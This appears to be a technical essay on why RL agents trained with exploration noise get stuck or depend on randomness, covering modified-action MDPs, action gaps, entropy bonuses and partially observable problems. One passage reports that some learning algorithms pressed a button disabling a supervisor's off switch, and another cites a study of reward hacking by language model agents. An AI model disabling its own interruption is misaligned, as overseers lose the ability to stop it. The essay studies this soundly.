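In the construction with P_ε, SARSA with ε = 0.1 estimates values for an environment in which one action in ten is random, while Q-learning estimates values for one with no random actions. During training, each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall. The usual grid has ten cells of cliff, so roughly a quarter of attempts to cross fail. Q-learning therefore earns less than SARSA during training, even though it has learned the correct values for an agent that never explores. If ε gradually falls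 to zero, both algorithms converge to the route along the edge.

If ε instead stays at 0.1 throughout training and drops to 0 only for the test, SARSA's policy still reaches the goal without the noise it adapted to. Its route along the top row takes 17 moves and the shortest takes 13, so the agent loses only four points.

### Whisky and gold

In cliff walking the amount of noise is fixed, but in the "whisky and gold" environment of Leike and colleagues the agent's behaviour can change it. A gold coin gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. A flask of whisky on the way gives a reward of 5, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9 for the rest of the episode. The agent can observe whether it has drunk. Leike and colleagues want the agent to walk around the flask.

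A drunk agent takes its preferred action with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325 and each of the other three with probability 0.225, so in open space it advances only 0.1 cells per step on average. If the gold is five cells away, the walk takes about 50 steps instead of five. At γ = 0.99, the delay reduces the gold's discounted value from 47.5 to roughly 30, a loss far larger than the whisky's reward.

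Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow twice, once with its normal Q-learning update and once with a SARSA update. Both versions explored at a fixed rate of 0.2 before drinking. They trained each version for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. The Q-learning version drank the whisky and scored lower, while the SARSA version learned to avoid it. Q-learning estimates values as if a drunk agent will walk straight to the gold, which would make the whisky 5 extra points with no drawback.

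The difference is narrow and depends on a detail of the set-up. Rainbow normally learns from the rewards of several consecutive steps, which reflect the random actions the agent actually took. With three-step returns, even the Q-learning version quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Leike and colleagues used one-step returns to keep the algorithm properly off-policy.

A test without any random actions would reverse the ranking. The drinker would collect 55 and the abstainer 50, ignoring discounting and any difference in route. If the evaluator removes only the ordinary exploration and keeps the whisky's effect, the abstainer still scores higher.

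*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) showed that Q-learning ignores interruptions that override the agent's actions and that SARSA does not. Leike and colleagues, who cite that earlier paper, likewise attributed the whisky result to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this explanation is incomplete.

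### When something changes the agent's actions

Langlois and Everitt add a function P_A(a|π, s) to the usual mathematical description of an environment. It gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The modification can be a supervisor's override, a faulty motor, exploration noise or the effects of whisky. What the agent does may therefore differ from its policy π.

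In an ordinary environment, three ways of defining a good policy agree: searching for the policy with the highest total reward, solving the equation behind Q-learning, and finding a policy that is greedy with respect to its own values, as SARSA does. When something modifies the agent's actions, the three can give different policies.

Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, so they aim for the highest reward in the environment with its modifications. Q-learning converges to the best policy for the environment without modifications, provided it keeps visiting every state and action. SARSA's result depends on which next action its update uses. "Virtual Sarsa" draws that action from the policy and, like Q-learning, ends up ignoring the modifications. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that was actually carried out, so it accounts for modifications in later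 steps but not for any modification of the current action. Both versions are on-policy, so whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict whether it adapts to modifications.

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms on a smaller whisky grid. They biased the drunk agent's random actions away from the goal because random actions do less harm in a small space. They examined the final policies without exploration noise, and each algorithm behaved the same way in every run. The main text and appendix of *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* give different numbers of runs (15 or 10) and different run lengths (100 million or 10 million steps).

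The table adds what the theory predicts for the cell with the hole at q = 1/3, if each slip counts as a replaced action:

| Algorithm | Modifications it takes into account | Drinks the whisky? | Predicted choice beside the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | None | Yes | North |
| Virtual Sarsa | None | Yes | North |
| Empirical Sarsa | Those in later steps | No | North |
| Evolution strategy (UH-CMA-ES) | All | No | West |

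Empirical Sarsa avoids the whisky because the harm comes later. Beside the hole, the harm comes from modification of the action being chosen, and Empirical Sarsa ignores that modification. It values north as if the step always succeeds, so it chooses north and falls half the time. Ignoring the modification is harmless with epsilon-greedy exploration because the random draw doesn't depend on the preferred action.

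The last column depends on how the training software records a slip. Suppose the agent chooses west and moves north. If the software records west as the action, the slip is transition noise and Q-learning learns to push west. If it records north, Q-learning learns that moving north leads straight to the goal. Langlois and Everitt similarly note that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would have avoided the whisky if the algorithms had learned from the actions before modification. In another environment, Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code slightly so that it learned from the action executed instead of the one proposed.

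Adapting to modified actions is not always desirable. In a second environment from the same collection, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless it first presses a button that disables the off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy, which avoided the whisky, pressed the button, while the two algorithms that drank the whisky did not.

In theory, Empirical Sarsa can also fail to converge because an action's value can change when the policy becomes deterministic. Langlois and Everitt construct an environment with one state and three actions. The first gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, the second gives −2 and ends it, and the third gives 1 and continues. If the policy chooses the third action with certainty, the environment carries out the second instead. With γ = 0.9, the third action is worth at least 2.8 if the policy sometimes chooses the first and never the second,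 so a greedy agent should always take the third. Once it does, that action's value drops to −0.8. So no policy is greedy with respect to its own values, and the algorithm has nothing to converge to. The example is artificial, but it shows that making a policy deterministic can lower the action values that were the reason for choosing it.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on a text version of the whisky grid without training them on it. The models' mean rewards ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, against an estimated maximum of about 45. These rewards alone don't show whether the models walked around the flask, because drinking from it adds 5.

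### Training with more or less noise than the test

The grids above show what perfect learning would produce, but real training is imperfect. Experiments that change the transition noise between training and testing give mixed results.

In *Noise and the Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved neural-network controllers in a simulator to avoid obstacles and seek light, then ran them on a real Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They varied the simulated noise and compared the robot's behaviour with the simulation. The match was very good when the noise was realistic and worse when it was not. They warned that a simulator with the wrong level of noise can reward behaviours that cannot work in reality. This result supports matching the noise in training to the noise in use. If the simulator is noisier than the robot, a policy may rely on noise that the robot lacks, as the Frozen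 Lake policy relies on slips that do not occur in the test.

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found cases where the opposite holds. They built 60 variations of simplified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout games. In the noisy versions, they added Gaussian noise to the transition probabilities, so the game occasionally jumped to a state that its normal rules would not allow. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 (low) or 0.5 (high). They trained one group of agents with this noise and another without it, then tested both groups with it.

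The agents trained without the noise often did better. In the main comparisons, Bono and colleagues trained SARSA and Q-learning agents for 1,000 episodes each and averaged the results over 500 agents. The advantage appeared in all three games, at both noise levels, and with both epsilon-greedy and softmax exploration. They also report consistent results for DQN on Pac-Man. In some variations, however, the agents trained with the noise did better.

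Where agents trained without noise outscored agents trained with it in the noisy game, the noise-trained agents had not found the best policy for that game. The noise probably made learning harder, while the noiseless games taught skills that still worked in noisy ones. Bono and colleagues also drew new noise before each game, which may have contributed. An agent could not learn one fixed pattern of jumps in the way that a Frozen Lake agent can learn to use sideways slips.

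They attribute the result to exploration. They measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two groups had visited. This share was larger on average in the variations where the agents trained with noise did better, which suggests that training without noise fails when it leaves out situations that occur in the noisy game. They also correlated this share with the advantage of training without noise. The correlation should be negative if their explanation is right, but the published coefficients are positive, 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. Either the sign or the definition of one of the quantities is probably wrong.

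The "noise-free" games were not deterministic, since the ghosts in Pac-Man still moved at random. The main comparison also adds noise at test time, whereas a deterministic test removes it. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that agents can sometimes cope with noise they never trained on, but little evidence about how agents that learned to rely on noise perform without it.

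## Why does training leave the stuck behaviour in place?

In a small maze it shouldn't. Suppose the maze is deterministic, the agent observes its full state, γ is below 1 and every cell has its own entry in a table of values. A bump pays nothing and returns the agent to the same state s, so it is worth γ times the value of s. Correct values therefore rank leaving above bumping, for both algorithms:

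Q-learning: Q\*(s, bump) = γV\*(s) < V\*(s) = Q\*(s, leave)

SARSA: Q^π(s, bump) = γV^π(s) < V^π(s) ≤ max Q^π(s, a)

The star marks values under the best policy, and π marks values under the agent's current, noisy policy. Both lines require V to be positive, which is true as long as the agent sometimes gets out. The second line holds, as in the last section, because V^π is an average of the action values.

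Q-learning corrects an overestimate slowly. Suppose its estimate is 0.99 for north and 1.2 for east. While east has the highest estimate, the target after a bump is γ times that estimate, so each bump shrinks it by a fraction α(1 − γ). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.1% per bump, and east drops below north after about 190 bumps. An agent that spends 40 steps bumping in the corner each episode needs five episodes to do this. With γ = 0.999, it needs ten times as many episodes.

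So when a trap survives long training, one of these conditions probably doesn't hold. The agent may be unable to see its full state, in which case it may need randomness however long it trains. The other possibilities concern how the values or probabilities of the actions compare.

### Ties

Now set γ to 1, charge nothing per step and let every episode run until the agent reaches the goal. A random step frees the agent sooner or later. If p is the escape probability and the cell to the north is worth 1, the value of the corner is

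V = p + (1 − p)V, which gives V = 1 for every p above 0

The corner has the same value as the cell beyond it, and pushing east has the same value as stepping north, so the greedy policy depends on how the software breaks ties. If the software picks the first of the tied actions and that action is east, the agent keeps pushing east forever in a deterministic test, even though its values are exactly right for the conditions it trained in.

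*Exercises 06*, a problem sheet from the Technical University of Munich, asks students about a robot that gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times. The robot maximises total reward but shows no improvement. Every policy that eventually escapes has a return of 1, so a slow escape earns the same reward as a fast one.

Without discounting, wrong value estimates can also become permanent. If Q-learning's estimate for east is 1.2, the target after a bump is also 1.2, so the error is zero and the agent learns nothing, however often it bumps. SARSA has the same problem whenever one bump follows another.

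The standard theory of shortest-path problems excludes such cases by assumption. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) explain in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* that the theory requires some policy to reach the goal from every state with certainty, and any policy that doesn't to have infinite cost. A zero-cost bump breaks the second requirement. If the costs are dropped and the aim is only to maximise the probability of reaching the goal, the equation for the values has several solutions, and repeated updates may settle on a wrong one. Kolobov and colleagues therefore describe an algorithm for this case that checks the greedy transitions for traps each time the values settle. If it finds a trap, it changes the values and continues.

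Discounting breaks the tie because each bump lowers the return by (1 − γ)V. *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Defazio and Graepel, 2014) reports convergence problems with SARSA on Atari without discounting, and poor scores when γ was above 0.9999. The paper does not investigate whether ties were the cause. Values of γ between 0.5 and 0.9 also worked badly.

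A penalty for each step also breaks the tie. With a penalty of c and γ = 1, a bump is worth V(s) − c, so leaving is better by c in every state, however far away the goal is. Bumping forever now incurs an infinite total penalty, as the theory requires. If the penalty is too large, though, the agent may do better by falling into a hole, which ends the episode.

The effect of a time limit depends on how the algorithm treats the last step. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. If the limit is part of the task, running out of time really ends the episode, and they recommend giving the agent the remaining time as an input. Such an agent may still stay in the corner without losing reward, but only until it has just enough time left to reach the goal. If the limit merely restarts training, they recommend adding the estimated value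 of the final state, as if the episode had continued. A PPO agent trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to make a simulated one-legged robot hop for at least a million steps. For an agent at the wall with γ = 1, however, this treatment removes the incentive to leave, so staying and leaving are tied again.

Training often treats the time limit as a real ending, but if the agent can't observe how much time is left, episodes seem to end at random. Pardo and colleagues point out that the apparent risk of ending depends on behaviour. Under a limit of T steps, an agent that never leaves its starting state sees a risk of 1/T per step, while one that always moves on sees none. At the wall with ε = 0.1 and 200 steps, about one bump in 6,300 is the last step of an episode. For Q-learning this is equivalent to a γ of 0.99984, which barely breaks the tie.

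### Small action gaps

Discounting replaces the tie with a difference that may be too small to learn. The first line of this section gives its size:

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, bump) = (1 − γ)V\*(s)

That is 1% of the state's value at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999. It is so small because Q\* is calculated for an agent that bumps once and then acts perfectly, which wastes only one step. Q\* doesn't include the loss from bumping forever, which is the state's entire value.

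A neural network's estimates are rarely accurate to 1%. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) states that errors of up to a given size can change the greedy action only where the action gap is at most twice that size. In a corner worth 1, with γ = 0.99, the greedy action can change if the estimate for the bump is 0.005 too high and the one for north is 0.005 too low. The errors need not favour bumping on average. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) notes that even errors with a mean of zero make greedy choices unstable when the gap is small. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1% of the state's value, the bump has the higher estimate 24% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5%, this rises to 44%.

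Atari agents have gaps like this. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier measurement of a DoubleDQN agent on the game Seaquest. The agent's average action value was 15 and its average action gap was 0.04, or about 0.3% of that value.

Each bump corrects the network only weakly, because while the bump has the highest estimate, its target is just 1% below that estimate. These corrections would add up in a table, but in a network, updates for other states also shift this estimate and can easily undo a change of 1%.

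SARSA gets a much clearer signal while the agent is stuck, because its estimates include the waiting. At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, they converge to 0.71 for east and 0.99 for north, so only a large error would keep the agent in the corner. After the agent has learned to go north, the gap shrinks back to about 0.01, and a small error can make the agent get stuck again.

Lowering γ seems an obvious way to widen the gap. It works near the goal and backfires further away, because the state's own value shrinks as well. If the goal is k moves away and pays 1, the gap between leaving and bumping is (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹:

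| γ | Gap 3 moves from the goal | Gap 50 moves from the goal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.0006 | 141 |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.0061 | 1.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.00095 | 1.05 |

The last column may matter more than the other two. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) concluded that low discount factors perform poorly mainly because action gaps differ in size between states, rather than because the gaps are too small, which was the usual explanation. They made the gaps more even by learning the values on a logarithmic scale. A cost per step with γ = 1 avoids the unevenness here, since the gap is c everywhere.

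### The consistent Bellman operator

Another remedy changes what the value of a bump means. An operator, in this context, is a rule that turns one set of value estimates into the next, and the Bellman operator is the one behind Q-learning:

TQ(s, a) = r + γ E[max Q(s′, b)]

Here E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions b. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, observe that for any action but the best, this rule describes an agent that changes its mind. It takes action a now, but if it finds itself back in s, it takes the best action instead. Their consistent Bellman operator makes the agent stick to its choice:

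T_C Q(s, a) = r + γ E[max Q(s′, b) if s′ ≠ s, or Q(s, a) if s′ = s]

Suppose the agent is in the corner and correctly estimates the value of north at 0.99. It tries to move east, bumps, receives 0 and stays in the corner. The ordinary rule sets the target for east to the discount factor, 0.99, times the value of the best action there, which is north. This gives 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98. The consistent rule instead multiplies the discount factor by the current estimate for east. After many repetitions, the estimate for east settles at 0.98 under the ordinary rule and at 0, the true value of bumping forever, under the consistent rule. The consistent rule therefore widens the gap between north and east from 0.01 to 0.99.

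If an action leaves the agent in place with probability P, the consistent operator divides its gap by 1 − γP. In Bellemare and colleagues' example, an agent can eat cake for an immediate reward, but each slice has a 50% chance of sending it permanently to a bad state. With γ = 0.99, the gap between abstaining and eating roughly doubles. Bellemare and colleagues also prove that the operator never changes which policy is best if the values are stored exactly. So where pushing against the edge is the right action on Frozen Lake's ice, as it often is, it would remain right.

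The consistent operator doesn't free a stuck agent any faster than the ordinary rule. While the bump has the highest estimate, the maximum in the ordinary rule is the bump's own estimate, so the two rules give the same target. Once north has the highest estimate, the consistent operator makes a relapse less likely. It recognises only a return to the same state in one step, so it doesn't help an agent that walks back and forth between two cells.

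Bellemare and colleagues tested the consistent operator on a simulated bicycle that has to stay upright and reach a goal a kilometre away. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride takes at least 50,000 steps. They computed the values on a coarse grid of states, with ten points for each of six variables. At first, the greedy policies from the ordinary operator circled the goal forever, entirely because of small gaps and approximation errors. The consistent operator soon produced policies that reached the goal. With eight points per variable, the ordinary operator never produced a policy that reached the goal, while the consistent one did.

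In Atari the screen seldom repeats exactly, so they used a related rule called advantage learning, which doesn't require checking whether the state is the same. It subtracts α[V(s) − Q(s, a)] from the ordinary target, where α is now a constant below 1, not the learning rate. At convergence, this divides every gap by 1 − α. They tried several values, including α = 0.9, which makes the gaps ten times as wide. A variant, persistent advantage learning, also favours repeating the previous action.

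They changed only this rule in DQN and trained on 60 games with sticky actions. Advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN in 37 games and the persistent variant in 35, and each scored significantly lower in one. In a second comparison, without sticky actions, advantage learning improved on DQN by a median of 8.4% and a mean of 27.0%, and the persistent variant by a median of 9.1% and a mean of 32.5%. On Asterix the best scores were 6,075 for DQN, 12,852 for advantage learning and 19,565 for the persistent variant. Wider gaps went with better play in these results, but the experiment didn't measure how often the agents got stuck. The value estimates also became more realistic, which could account for part of the gain.

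*A Family of Robust Stochastic Operators for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that widening the gap beyond a certain point can make the method miss the best policy, and proposes operators that widen it at random instead.

More recent work widens the gaps by changing the network's design. Nagarajan and colleagues add a final layer that takes one number per action and adds a multiple of the average of these numbers to each. The average then accounts for most of what the actions have in common, so the network can represent the differences. Across 57 Atari games, the layer improved DQN's overall performance and widened the gap relative to the average value in a large majority of games. They don't yet know why the layer affects the gap.

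### Shorter time steps

The bicycle is hard partly because the agent decides so often. Suppose the agent at the wall decides ten times as often as before. To look equally far ahead in seconds, it needs a γ of 0.99^0.1, or about 0.999. A bump now wastes a tenth as much time, so its value is only 0.1% below the state's value, instead of 1%. If the network's errors stay the same size, they are ten times larger relative to that difference.

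Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove the general version. If δt is the length of a time step, then under suitable smoothness assumptions

Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

so the effect of any single action shrinks in proportion to the step. In the limit Q equals V for every action and has no information about which is better. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result to agents that learn the whole distribution of returns. Their gaps also vanish, though more slowly.

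Tallec and colleagues propose a remedy based on an idea of Leemon Baird's from the 1990s. The agent learns V and a rescaled advantage A = (Q − V)/δt with separate networks. For a bump, A stays close to −0.01V however short the step is, so the agent can still rank its actions. They compared this method with DDPG on five simulated control tasks, averaging over five runs. Their method worked well across different step lengths on three tasks (Pendulum, BipedalWalker and Ant). With shorter steps, DDPG got worse on Ant and Half-Cheetah and more erratic on Pendulum. Noise obscured the comparison on Cartpole, and the new method wasn't clearly robust on Half-Cheetah either.

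Short time steps also weaken the noise. Tallec and colleagues show that epsilon-greedy exploration averages out as the time step δt goes to 0, so the agent moves along a fixed path, as if it always took a blend of its preferred action and the average random one. An agent that needs a run of random actions in the same direction will hardly ever get it, even with ε above 0.

Defazio and Graepel noticed something similar on Atari, where a single random action barely changes the state. They speculate that epsilon-greedy action selection explores little there and mainly adds jitter, which breaks up loops and repeated useless actions. If so, much of the benefit of random actions in training disappears in a deterministic test. Even with this jitter, the agent made no progress in some runs, particularly on Zaxxon and Montezuma's Revenge, and hit the episode limit with zero reward.

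### Flat action distributions

Training with sampled actions can leave a trap in place even when the value estimates are correct. Suppose the corner has two exits, and PPO has learned to bump with probability 0.4 and to take each exit with probability 0.3. The sampled policy leaves after 1.7 steps on average. The greedy policy never leaves, because bumping is the most likely single action even though the two exits have a combined probability of 0.6.

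Fixing the stuck behaviour would barely increase the expected return that training optimizes. If either exit leads to a cell worth 1 and γ is 0.99, the corner is worth 0.983 under the sampled policy and 0.99 for an agent that always leaves at once, a gain of less than 1%.

An entropy bonus reduces the incentive further. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

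PPO usually adds βH to its objective, with a small coefficient β, so that the policy doesn't settle on one action too early. Keshari, whose ProcGen agents used β = 0.01, notes that the bonus keeps entropy raised by design. If we treat the action values as fixed, the policy that maximises expected value plus bonus is

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

What matters is therefore the size of the gap compared with β. In the corner with two exits, solving for the values and probabilities together gives 43% for each exit and 14% for the bump at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 it gives 35%, 35% and 30%. (The numbers depend on the scale of the rewards, and many PPO implementations rescale their learning signal.)

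The bump ranks last among the actions in both cases, so an entropy bonus alone doesn't cause the stuck behaviour. But it makes the action probabilities so similar that a small error can make the wrong action the most likely one. Such an error barely changes the policy's behaviour when actions are sampled, but argmax then picks the wrong action every time.

Lowering β towards the end of training should help. The exits then become more probable than the bump if their values are even slightly higher. If the bump becomes more probable instead, the value of the corner falls, reaching 0.91 when the bump has a probability of 90%, and this gives training a stronger signal to correct the mistake. Another option is to add up the probabilities of actions that have the same effect before taking the argmax. This would fix this example, but it didn't fix greedy play in the ProcGen games where Keshari tried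 it.

### Repair at run time

If a trained policy still gets stuck, one can prevent it from looping without changing the policy itself. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) measured how much this helps in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*. They trained graph neural networks, which take a set of objects and the relations between them as input, to estimate how far a planning problem is from being solved. The greedy policy moves to the next state with the lowest estimate and, if several are tied, takes the first of them.

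Ståhlberg and colleagues ran the same networks in two ways. In one, the greedy policy acted alone, and in the other, the software kept a list of visited states and chose the best successor that wasn't on it. A run failed if no unvisited successor was left or if it didn't reach the goal within 1,000 steps. They deliberately added no randomness, remarking that random choices help to avoid cycles but make the results less clear.

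| Type of problem | Test problems | Solved by the greedy policy alone | Solved without revisiting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, Delivery, Gripper and Miconic | 171 | 171 | 171 |
| Visitall (visit cells of a grid) | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Spanner (collect tools, tighten nuts) | 41 | 24 | 30 |
| Reward (reach some cells, avoid others) | 15 | 3 | 11 |
| Logistics (deliver packages by truck and plane) | 28 | 0 | 17 |
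| Total | 269 | 209 | 243 |

The rule fixed 34 of the 60 failures. Since these problems are deterministic and have no dead ends, a greedy policy that never reaches the goal must eventually repeat a state, so the failures are traps in the sense used here. However, they did not come from training with noise, because the networks learned from states the software had listed in advance and no agent explored at random. The comparison is evidence about approximation errors and how well a memory compensates for them.

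The errors in Logistics arose because the network couldn't determine which city a package was in while the package was inside a truck. In Reward and Spanner, they arose because it couldn't measure distances longer than its number of layers. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added the missing facts to the Logistics states, the greedy policy alone solved 4 of the 28 problems, and with the rule it solved all 28. With the rule but without the added facts, the Logistics solutions were almost ten times as long as the shortest ones, on the 15 problems where both were known, because the agent got out of its loops by wandering.

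At the wall, the rule works immediately. Pushing east leads to the corner. The corner and the cell to the west are both on the list, so the agent goes north. But the rule requires the agent to know where each action leads before it acts, and a DQN or PPO agent has no model that predicts this. It could instead avoid repeating an action that has just left its observation unchanged, which would be enough for a frozen Breakout screen but not for a longer loop.

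The rule also assumes that the software can recognise a state it has seen before. A clock or a flickering pixel in the observation would make every state look new and disable the rule. If the observation leaves something out, the rule may block a new state that looks familiar.

Finally, the rule assumes that a good path never needs to visit the same state twice. This is true of deterministic problems in which the agent sees everything, but not on ice. In the icy cell with a hole beside it, the best policy at q = 1/3 is to push at the wall and usually stay put. The rule would forbid that and make the agent risk the hole.

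## When does an agent need randomness however long it trains?

An agent needs randomness when two situations that call for different actions look the same to it and it has no memory to tell them apart. More training can't remove this need, because the best policy available to the agent may be random.

### Two cells that look the same

*Reinforcement Learning Tutorial 8, Week 9* (Andreadis, 2025) works through an example from a lecture by David Silver. In a row of five cells, the goal lies south of the middle cell, and a pit lies south of each end cell. The second and fourth cells look identical.

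The other three cells are easy because the agent just steps inwards from either end and south from the middle. It should go east in the second cell and west in the fourth, but a memoryless policy chooses from the current observation alone, so it has to do the same thing in both. If it always goes west from these cells, an agent in the fourth reaches the goal in two steps, while an agent in the second walks to the west end, comes back, and repeats this forever. If it always goes east, the agent in the fourth cell gets stuck instead. Either way, a deterministic policy succeeds from only half of the starts outside the middle cell.

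Now let the agent flip a coin in the two identical cells, and let E be the expected number of steps from either of them. Half the time it steps to the middle and then south to the goal. Otherwise it spends two steps going to the end and back, and flips again:

E = ½ × 2 + ½ × (2 + E), which gives E = 4

The agent now succeeds from every start and takes at most 20 steps 99.9% of the time. If the coin lands on east with probability p, the average number of steps over the two starts is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which is smallest at p = ½.

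| Behaviour in the two identical cells | Average steps | Average value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Always west | Never arrives from one side | 0.495 |
| West 95%, east 5% | 21.1 | 0.854 |
| Coin flip | 4 | 0.971 |
| West first, then east after seeing the west end (needs memory) | 3 | 0.980 |
| The right way every time (needs full observation) | 2 | 0.990 |

The second row shows the result of epsilon-greedy choice at ε = 0.1, if the agent chooses only between east and west and makes no random moves elsewhere. With this noise, the agent escapes the bad side, but it takes 40 steps on average.

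Random transitions can replace randomness in the policy. Andreadis notes that if moves sometimes go off at right angles, the agent can try to move north or south in the identical cells and rely on slips to move it sideways. This policy is deterministic and memoryless, but the agent never leaves the cell once the slipping stops.

### Why the theorem about deterministic policies still holds

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A standard theorem guarantees that every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. Choosing randomly among actions can't improve on it, because the expected value is only an average of those actions' values.

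The corridor is also an MDP, and its optimal policy is deterministic: go east in the second cell and west in the fourth. The theorem covers policies that map states to actions, but this agent can only map observations to actions, so it can't follow that policy. An MDP with this restriction is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The averaging argument fails here because the same choice applies in both cells and also affects how often the agent visits each.

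Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved that the best memoryless random policy can be better than the best memoryless deterministic one by any margin. Their example has two states that look identical. In each state, one action pays R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action pays −R and leaves it where it is. The two actions swap roles between the states. A deterministic policy earns R at most once and then loses R at every step, whereas a coin flip averages 0. The difference in return is

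R(2γ − 1) / (1 − γ)

which grows without limit as R grows, provided γ is above ½. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the deterministic policy earns at best −8 and the coin flip 0. An agent that alternates between the actions earns at least 8, but it has to remember which action comes next. Full observation would earn 10. So randomness recovers only part of what the missing information costs.

Singh and colleagues also showed that Q-learning loses one of its main advantages in such problems. It still converges if the exploring policy is fixed, but its values average over the hidden states, weighted by how often that policy visits each. Suppose the agent in the corridor goes west 95% of the time. Then 95% of its visits to the identical cells are to the second cell, where east is right. Singh and colleagues' formula gives Q-values of 0.989 for east and 0.970 for west. If the agent acts on these estimates,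 it starts getting stuck in the fourth cell instead, and the ranking should reverse again. A checkpoint from any point in this cycle fails from one side of the corridor in a deterministic test.

The best random policy need not choose its actions with equal probability. Parr (2024), in *Policy Search*, reproduces a corridor from Sutton and Barto's textbook with three cells that all look the same and a reward of −1 per step. In the middle cell, left and right are swapped. An agent that chooses right with probability p needs (4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p)) steps on average to reach the goal. This is smallest at p ≈ 0.59, where the return is about −11.6. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 gets about −44 if it prefers right and −82 if it prefers left. With ε = 0 it never reaches the goal. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) has a problem with three states and no useful observation,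 in which the best policy takes one of its two actions with probability about 0.39.

These examples show that partial observability can make randomness necessary, but it doesn't always. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes that several older studies found random memoryless policies to be better, while experiments from 2023 raise doubts about how generally that holds.

### New levels contain hidden state

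An agent can face the same difficulty even when the screen shows everything. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) consider agents that train on a limited set of levels and then play new ones. Such an agent hasn't seen enough levels to know what every screen implies, so several environments are consistent with its training, and they can differ in what happens on a new level.

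Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge). Let D be the training data and P(M|D) the probability that the true environment is M, given that data. Each episode draws one M from this distribution and keeps it until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), of which the agent observes only s. If the prior beliefs behind P(M|D) are right, the expected test score of a policy π equals its score in this POMDP:

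J(π) = average of J_M(π) over M drawn from P(M|D)

The best policy for new levels is therefore the best policy for a partially observed problem. That policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory generally needs to randomize its actions.

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a guessing task built from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten categories. The agent sees one picture and names a category. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and sees the same picture again, for up to 20 guesses. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and, to rule out poor exploration, began with every possible guess for every picture already in its replay memory. On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly the first time or repeated the same wrong guess until it reached the limit.

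The experiment compared DQN with an agent that guesses at random after a first mistake and one that tries the categories from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, but DQN did worst on new pictures. It had learned to make no mistakes on the training pictures, so training did not teach it what to do after one.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure of one category, considers the other nine equally likely, and is right about these odds. The expected number of wrong guesses is then:

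| Policy | No limit | Limit of 20 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest category | Infinite | 2.0 |
| Uniformly random | 9 | 7.9 |
| Random, in proportion to the probabilities | 9 | 1.9 |
| Random, in proportion to their square roots | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Likeliest first, then uniformly random | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Likeliest first, then the others in turn | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ghosh and colleagues derive the square-root rule as the best memoryless policy when there is no limit and no discounting. Here it guesses the most likely category only half the time. But with a limit of 20, a random policy without memory is hardly better than repeating the same guess, because the limit caps the loss. The two policies in the bottom rows do much better under both conditions, but both must remember at least that a guess has failed.

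### Nearly always right, yet worse than random

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a deterministic policy can be optimal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 and still have a lower expected score than uniformly random play. The proof uses two possible environments. An action called "switch" gives a reward of 1 per step in the likely one and −c in the unlikely one, which has probability δ, while "stay" always gives 0. Always switching averages 1 − (c + 1)δ per step, and random play averages half of that. If c is large enough, both averages are negative, so random play scores higher. With δ = 0.01 and c = 199, always switching averages −1 and random play averages −0.5.

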